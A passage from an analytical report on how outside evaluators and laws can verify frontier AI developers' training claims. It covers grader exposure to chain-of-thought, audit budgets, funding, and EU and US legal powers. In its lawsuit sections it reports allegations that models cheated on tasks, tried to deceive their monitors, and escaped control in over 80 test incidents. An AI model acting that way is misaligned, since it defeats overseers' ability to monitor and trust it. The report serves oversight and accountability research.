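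The evaluator also has to pay for its own security. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) describes two near-misses. In March, attackers stole a key to an account for public models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's public systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it increased its spending on security.

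METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This limits what any one person can leak, but it may also prevent a colleague who has seen a similar fault elsewhere from helping.

Developers still risk leaks if they keep evaluators out. Goyal and colleagues note that people with ordinary query access have worked out characteristics of proprietary models, extracted their training data and used their outputs to train other models.

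### Trading access for data and compute

Goyal and colleagues asked whether an auditor with limited access could compensate with more data or compute. In their framework, a researcher starts with a property ψ whose true value is known, such as whether an answer is a lie. The researcher then trains a small neural network *h*, called a probe, to produce an estimate *h*(*S*) of ψ from the information *S* that an auditor could obtain.

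The researcher then varies three resources. Access, ℓ, is how far into the model the auditor can see, from outputs alone to the hidden layers (the internal stages of its calculation). Data, *n*, is the number of queries or transcripts. Compute, *p*, is the number of adjustable values in the probe. For each combination, the researcher tries several probe designs and records the best score, *P*(ℓ, *n*, *p*). Curves drawn through combinations with equal scores show how much of one resource can replace another. If a curve runs parallel to the access axis, for example, more access doesn't improve the score.

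Goyal and colleagues tried this on three tasks:

| Task | Models tested | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | Queries and a larger probe |
| Detect a developer that answers a query with the model's response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | Access |
| Detect lies | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | Access to one hidden layer |

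More queries reduced the average error in estimating the gap between groups by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The outputs already contained the information needed to estimate the gap, so the auditor mainly needed enough of them.

The score for the other two tasks was the chance that a probe would rank a random dishonest answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing would score about 0.5. A probe that saw only the classifier's yes-or-no prediction scored about 0.5 at detecting substituted responses, however much data or compute it had. Each prediction was plausible and didn't show which input had produced it.

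For lie detection, extra transcripts were a better substitute for access to hidden layers. A probe with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers averaged 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 of a probe with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. With both 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, the score rose to 0.98. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average. But the probes learned to recognise particular kinds of lie. With maximum data and access, they averaged 0.99 on the kind they had trained on and only 0.67 on others.

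None of these numbers gives an exchange rate between compute and document review. In the experiments, "compute" means the size of a probe, which had at most 200,000 adjustable values, so the results don't show how much an evaluator could achieve with $400,000 of credits. The researchers also knew the right answers in advance, whereas an evaluator has to find out whether the records are complete before relying on them.

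The result on substituted responses does carry over in a general way, because more computing can't recover information missing from the evidence. If a developer provides transcripts but not the text that graders received, an evaluator can't learn what the graders read, however many times they search the transcripts. The poor scores on unfamiliar lies suggest that an evaluator should test an automated log reader on several kinds of planted fault before trusting it when it finds nothing wrong.

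Researchers could measure how much of one resource makes up for the lack of another in document review by planting faults in the records of a mock training run. They could give different teams summaries, code or grader inputs, and vary their working days and credits. The share of faults each team found would show, for example, how many extra days make up for not seeing the code. Goyal and colleagues mention the length of an audit as another resource that their framework could vary.

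### An illustrative budget for one claim

Suppose an evaluator wants to check the claim that no grader or reward function received chain-of-thought text in the reinforcement learning of one model. The budget below is hypothetical and rests on these assumptions:

- The developer has a complete list of the relevant runs. They used 200 environments and left 10 million stored episodes, with the text each grader received.
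- An evaluator costs $2,000 a day including overheads. A member of the developer's staff costs $4,000, including the value of postponed work.
- The average grader input is 2,000 tokens long and the average chain of thought is 10,000. A language model can read a million tokens for $2.
- The original weight updates cost $20 million to compute.
- Each deeper review includes the work of the shallower ones. Release delays and leaks are left out.

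| | Documents and interviews | Code and a sample of episodes | Full scan and re-execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | 20 days, $40,000 | 120 days, $240,000 | 360 days, $720,000 |
| Developer's staff | 10 days, $40,000 | 40 days, $160,000 | 150 days, $600,000 |
| Compute and credits | None | $20,000 | $1,240,000 |
| Premises and devices | $5,000 | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| **Total** | **$85,000** | **$440,000** | **$2,620,000** |
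| Added assurance | Shows how the system was meant to work and may expose a false claim; limited assurance at most | Covers every environment's code, with a 95% chance of finding exposure that affects 0.1% of episodes | Searches every stored grader input, with a 93% chance of selecting a false segment if 5% of segments are false |

In the code review, evaluators who trace three environments a day need about 67 days to cover all 200. Reading 3,000 random grader inputs at three minutes each takes another 19 days. That leaves 34 days for checking the run list, interviewing staff and writing the report. The sampling figure assumes readers recognise every exposure they see.

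For the full scan, a language model compares all 10 million grader inputs with the matching chains of thought. It reads 120 billion tokens, which costs $240,000. Repeating 50 of the run's 1,000 segments takes 5% of the original compute and costs another $1 million.

Most of that $1 million buys assurance that the records are authentic. Repeating a weight update can't show what a grader read, so a reader worried about honest mistakes would get better value by adding only the scan to the code review. That would cost $680,000, plus the time to test the classifier. Re-execution is worth paying for when the reader suspects somebody has falsified the records.

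The cheapest review is enough to decide whether a claim deserves further checking. For a claim that users rely on when they monitor a model's reasoning, the code review seems a reasonable minimum. Its cost would rise quickly if the developer had no complete run list or had thrown away the grader inputs.

### Whether six people can audit a frontier developer

UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared METR's team to the inspectors regulators place in the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thought the comparison worked against Anthropic. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Large banks have teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of examined practice. Krell expects six researchers with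 employee-level access to spend most of their capacity keeping up with the documents, while also having to design their own tests.

His objection is convincing for an opinion on a whole company but much weaker for a single claim. Apollo's pilot provides 480 working days for four claims. If Apollo divides the time equally, each claim gets 120 days, the same as the code review in the budget. But Apollo's claims are broader than the one about grader inputs, so 120 days may cover less of each one.

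Reviewing only the environments that seem risky also saves a lot of time if evaluators choose well, but a default setting shared across environments can expose reasoning in ones that nobody considers risky. Checking a random sample of the remaining environments gives some protection, though not against very rare faults.

Automated reading helps reviewers cover more records but gives them more material to check. In the Hugging Face investigation, GPT-5.6 Sol produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which were often difficult to understand. Reading a thousand pages at three minutes each takes 50 hours, about a third of the 18 person-days on site, not including the time needed to compare the analysis with the transcripts.

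Developers could save reviewers the most labour by designing their internal controls well. For example, if one shared function removes the reasoning from every episode, the reviewers' work grows with the number of ways to bypass that function rather than the number of episodes.

Krell's proposed test is whether Anthropic adds embedded evaluators as its models become more capable. The number of claims and separate training systems would be a better guide to the staff needed. Six people could support a precise statement about one model's graders. If they also had to cover cybersecurity, staff conduct and every internal model, they would leave large areas unexamined and should list those areas in their report.

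### Who should pay

Companies pay for their own financial audits, so a review isn't automatically worthless because the developer paid for it. The danger is that auditors may soften their findings to win future work. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in CNBC's article whether an auditor would lose business after an unfavourable report. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, fears that evaluators who depend on large developers for revenue will start approving whatever they see.

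Donations avoid that pressure. METR relies on foundations and other donors, and gets a small part of its income from a technical contract with the European AI Office. It can't take donations that frontier developers' employees make or direct. But donors can change their priorities, and regular reviews of every frontier developer would need funding every year.

Evaluators who refuse a fee still depend partly on the developer's money. In the illustrative budget, the deepest review costs $2.62 million, and the developer covers $1.9 million of that if it supplies everything except the evaluators' time. It could weaken the review by cutting the credits or keeping the rate limit low. The agreement should fix the credits, rate limits and staff hours before the work begins, and the report should record any later reduction.

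A pooled fund, one of the long-term options that Anthropic favours, would end direct payments from developers to their evaluators. Each developer could contribute according to how much computing it uses for training, and the fund could pay evaluators for several years at a time, regardless of what they find. The PCAOB already gets most of its money from a levy on listed companies and brokers.

Such a fund would also need to choose the evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI decide who reviews them, so even evaluators with guaranteed funding would still have a reason to stay on good terms with them. If the fund assigned evaluators, developers could object to individuals over security or conflicts of interest, but they couldn't switch to a friendlier organisation after an unfavourable report.

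## Legal powers and duties over training records

Outside evaluators have mostly seen only what developers chose to show them. A law could change this by requiring developers to keep training records, giving someone the power to demand them, or requiring an independent auditor to examine them. None of the measures in this table clearly does all three for the records that matter most for checking a claim about training, such as run configurations, stored episodes and grader inputs.

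| Measure | Status | Must the developer keep training records? | Who can demand access? | Must an independent auditor examine them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; Commission can enforce its rules on general-purpose models since August 2026 | A written description of training, but not every log | The European Commission | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; audits start in 2028 | No | The auditor, if the audit reasonably requires them | Only if needed to test compliance |
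| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No general duty | State officials receive set reports, not training records | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted; takes effect in January 2027 | No general duty | State officials receive set reports, not training records | No |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill, in committee in September 2026 | Only materials that support a verifier's report, for five years | Auditors, licensed verifiers and federal officials | Only if needed for the audit or assessment |
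| White House Accord | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | No | Nobody | Promises an external auditor, without legal force |

### The European Union

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires a company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to write technical documentation and keep it up to date. Annex XI lists what the documentation must cover, including the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the model is designed to optimise for, where the training data came from, and how much computing the training used. An honest account of what a model is designed to optimise for should mention any reward that depends on the chain of thought. But the developer writes this account itself, much as it writes a system card, and could comply even if it had deleted every stored episode.

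Under Article 91 of the act, the Commission may request the documentation and any additional information it needs to assess whether the developer has complied. If the information isn't enough, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it may evaluate the model under Article 92 and appoint independent experts to help. It may request access to the model through programming interfaces or other technical means, "including source code".

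It is unclear how far those words apply to training. Article 92 treats source code as a means of access to the model, and a developer could argue that this covers the code that runs the model but not the code that computed its rewards during training. Article 91 looks like a better way to obtain grader inputs, though the Commission would have to connect its request to a duty in the act, and the act doesn't forbid grading the chain of thought. If a developer stated in its documentation that no grader read the reasoning, the Commission could reasonably ask for evidence that this was accurate.

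The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing a request for information or giving an incomplete or misleading answer. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million. The Commission gained these powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It doesn't have to announce its requests, so outsiders may not hear of one unless it leads to a public decision. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models they released before August 2025 into compliance, which may delay scrutiny of older models whose outputs helped to train newer ones.

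Developers may sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show compliance. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that signatories must give external evaluators "appropriate" access to models, information and time, but that the code doesn't specify what this means in practice. Appropriate access may follow "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes.

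Charnock and colleagues propose a level of access for each phrase. At the lowest level, evaluators can query the model and receive minimal information about it. At the next, they also get limited access to its internals and substantial information. At the highest, they get full access to its internals and comprehensive information, which can include details of the training data. The Commission hasn't necessarily adopted this reading. A developer that provided only the lowest level of access would show evaluators almost nothing about training. The evaluations test what a model can do, so even the highest level wouldn't amount to an audit of a training claim.

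### What an Illinois auditor would test

Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers when its governor signed SB 315 in early July 2026. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the law with those in California, New York and the EU, which rely mainly on developers' own assessments and disclosures.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first meet these conditions, whichever is later.

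The auditor checks compliance with section 10 of the act, which contains three main duties. The developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Catastrophic risks are those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

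The act doesn't direct the auditor to test any particular fact about training, so the scope of the audit depends largely on what the developer has promised, and a developer can narrow it by promising less. Suppose a framework states only that the company will monitor its agents' chains of thought, and the auditor finds the monitors running on every agent and reports that the developer complied. That report could be correct even if graders had penalised worrying statements throughout training, leaving the monitors with little to find. If the framework also promised that no grader would receive the chain of thought, the auditor would need to examine grader code and inputs.

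The ban on misleading statements can also give auditors a reason to examine training records. A developer might argue in a risk report that its model is safe because monitors can read its reasoning, and that nobody trained against that reasoning. If graders had read the reasoning, the statement could be materially false, and an auditor checking compliance with section 10 would have reason to check the records. But the ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. The exemption might cover a claim made false by an accidental exposure like Anthropic's or OpenAI's, though a developer would find it harder to call its claim reasonable if it had never read a sample of its graders' inputs.

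The auditor may see "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. The act doesn't expressly give the auditor access to staff or live systems. Without that access, it would be harder to search for training runs missing from a list. The act also has no separate penalty for withholding a record, though a serious refusal might mean the developer had failed to obtain the audit the act requires.

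The act's record-keeping rules are its weakest part for checking a training claim. A developer must keep the unredacted audit report for as long as it deploys a frontier model plus five years, and must keep for five years anything it redacts from a published document. But it has no duty to keep the configurations or episodes that the auditor might want. If a developer deleted its episodes after 90 days and the auditor arrived at the end of the year, about three-quarters of that year's episodes would be gone.

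Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", although Brundage and colleagues found no sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI. The report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", assess its internal controls, and describe the audit's methods and the information reviewed. The act doesn't specify whether the audit must provide reasonable or limited assurance, so readers will have to judge from the methods how much to trust the conclusion.

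The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the audit's result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The Illinois General Assembly didn't define "financial interest", so a shared business like the one between Anthropic and Accenture could lead to a dispute over whether the auditor is eligible.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and explain the nature of its redactions as far as confidentiality allows. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The $1 million maximum is more than twice the $440,000 cost of the illustrative code review, but far less than the $70 million that a one-week delay could cost in the earlier example.

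### California and New York

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that SB 315 closely follows California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act in its definitions, thresholds and structure. All three laws are built around published frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports. Illinois added the audit, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (August 2026) found no counterpart to it in California or New York law.

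As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and its AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors with rules for their conduct. Neither version would have required developers to hire an auditor. California still had no audit duty like Illinois's when Latham & Watkins compared the laws.

Incident reports are also a poor substitute for access to training records. Goyal and colleagues note that OpenAI didn't have to report the Hugging Face attack under SB 53, which defines critical safety incidents narrowly, around death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. The attack happened during an evaluation. Even if an incident were reportable, the developer would have to describe only the incident, not the training that preceded it.

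### The proposed federal law

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. The House referred it that day to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that in mid-September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill could reach a floor vote in December. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

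The text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would create two kinds of review:

| | Annual compliance audit | Assessment by a licensed verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years |
| What the reviewer decides | Whether the developer followed its own framework | Whether the framework, governance, monitoring and mitigations are adequate |
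| Access | Materials, records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the audit | The same, unredacted and on request |
| Frequency | Every year | Ongoing, with a report at least every six months |

The compliance audit has the same weakness as the Illinois one, because the developer's own promises determine what the auditor tests. The bill limits this problem by requiring a new Under Secretary of Commerce to set minimum requirements for frameworks. Those requirements could include a rule on how developers protect or disclose the use of the chain of thought in training, but the bill doesn't mention one.

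The verifier would have more reason to look at training, because it would need to know whether the reasoning the monitors read is still informative to judge whether a developer's monitoring is adequate. The grader inputs bear directly on that. The bill leaves the choice of methods largely to the verifier's licensed plan and to future regulations, so it doesn't guarantee that anyone would check a particular training claim. It does require the verifier's report to describe any material limit on access, so readers should find out if a developer refused to provide grader inputs, unless the developer could justify redacting that passage.

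Developers and verifiers would have to keep each unredacted assessment report and its supporting materials for at least five years. Federal officials could ask to see them, and the Under Secretary could order another assessment to reproduce or validate the findings. Supporting materials would presumably include grader inputs that a verifier relied on, but not episodes that the developer had deleted before the verifier arrived.

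The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Unless the order stated otherwise, it would also cover later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs. To enforce the order against those later models, officials would usually need records of which models' outputs went into each fine-tuning dataset, because they could rarely find this out by testing the finished models.

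The bill would also stop states from imposing or enforcing their own frontier rules on risk transparency, independent audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. If Congress passed the bill in its current form, it could block the Illinois audits before the first one took place. Auditors under the bill would have broader access than those in Illinois, but they would check only whether a developer complied with its own framework. Illinois auditors would also check the developer's transparency reports and public statements about catastrophic risk.

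A separate part of the legislative package would override state laws on how companies build AI models. The override would last three years unless Congress renewed it. Saxena reports that it would apply to California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. They promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court.

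An auditor hired under the accord has no legal right to any record. If a developer withholds its grader inputs, the auditor can accept the limit, report it or resign. In Illinois from 2028, an auditor refused the same inputs could cite a statutory right of access, and the developer would risk a penalty if it ended the year without a proper audit. The accord already applies, however, and a company could use it to offer more access than any of these laws require.

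A company can face legal consequences if it misdescribes how it kept a voluntary promise. Suppose a developer announced that an independent auditor had confirmed how it trained a model, when the auditor had seen only a policy document. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or a state attorney general could challenge the announcement as deceptive, even though neither could force the developer to hire an auditor.

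### Investigations and lawsuits

An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. The FTC can issue a civil investigative demand, an order to produce documents, answer written questions or testify, and can ask a court to enforce it. Such investigations are normally confidential, so the public may learn nothing about the records the FTC obtains unless the agency sues, settles or publishes a report.

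California has gone further with OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta's office issued the company an investigative subpoena in October and sued it in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The state alleges unfair competition and public nuisance, both under general laws. The FRONTIER Act would leave states free to enforce such laws if they don't target AI developers.

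The case is mainly about how OpenAI tested its models and what it told the public about safety. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta's office calling the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". But the case also concerns training. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports an allegation that OpenAI trained models that cheat on tasks and try to deceive their monitors, while its promises about safety were deceptive. Either side could reasonably want records of the training episodes in which the models learned this behaviour, and of the rewards they received, to support or rebut the allegation.

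OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out one company over a problem every major developer has identified. He said OpenAI had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand and address it. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The complaint shows how an official investigation can cover questions that a voluntary one leaves out. The outside researchers had agreed to a scope that excluded whether the Hugging Face attack was part of a wider pattern. But International Business Times UK reports that OpenAI disclosed to Bonta's office over 80 cases in which agents escaped its control during testing. The company reported these cases itself, and most may have been much less serious than the attack. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta describing the attack as "only one of 80 known incidents".

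If the suit survives OpenAI's early objections, the state can use discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. This could produce several things that evaluators in OpenAI's pilots can't insist on:

- Internal messages and drafts, including ones that show why staff changed a grader or restarted a run. The pilots give evaluators no access to OpenAI's Slack.
- Sworn testimony from people the state chooses, including former employees. A witness who lies under oath risks prosecution.
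- Records from cloud providers and contractors, which would help to show whether OpenAI's own records are complete.
- A duty to preserve relevant evidence. A court can penalise a company that destroys it, so a routine 90-day deletion schedule may have to stop.

The duty to preserve evidence may matter most for stored episodes, which developers would otherwise have good reasons to delete. The duty generally begins once a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit, so it doesn't cover episodes that a developer deleted in the ordinary course of business before then.

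Discovery also has drawbacks as a way to check training claims. The state can demand only evidence relevant to its case, and OpenAI can ask the court to narrow the requests or keep trade secrets under seal. Lawyers for each side will look for evidence that helps them win, so the records that become public may be less representative than a random sample. Employees may be guarded when company lawyers sit beside them. The parties could also settle before anyone outside the case sees any of the training records.

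The possible penalties give OpenAI a reason to contest what counts as a violation. California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves, so 400 violations by one defendant would come to $1 million. It also wants the company to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and change its practices. A court could order independent audits or better record-keeping, and could punish OpenAI if it disobeyed.

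Congress may offer another way to obtain training records. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes incoming committee leaders' promises to investigate AI companies. A committee can subpoena documents and witnesses without first alleging that a company broke the law, and can publish much of what it learns. It would still need technical staff who knew which records to request. A subpoena for "all documents about training" could return millions of pages without the grader inputs, whereas a request for the inputs to every grader used in one named model's training would be much harder to misunderstand.
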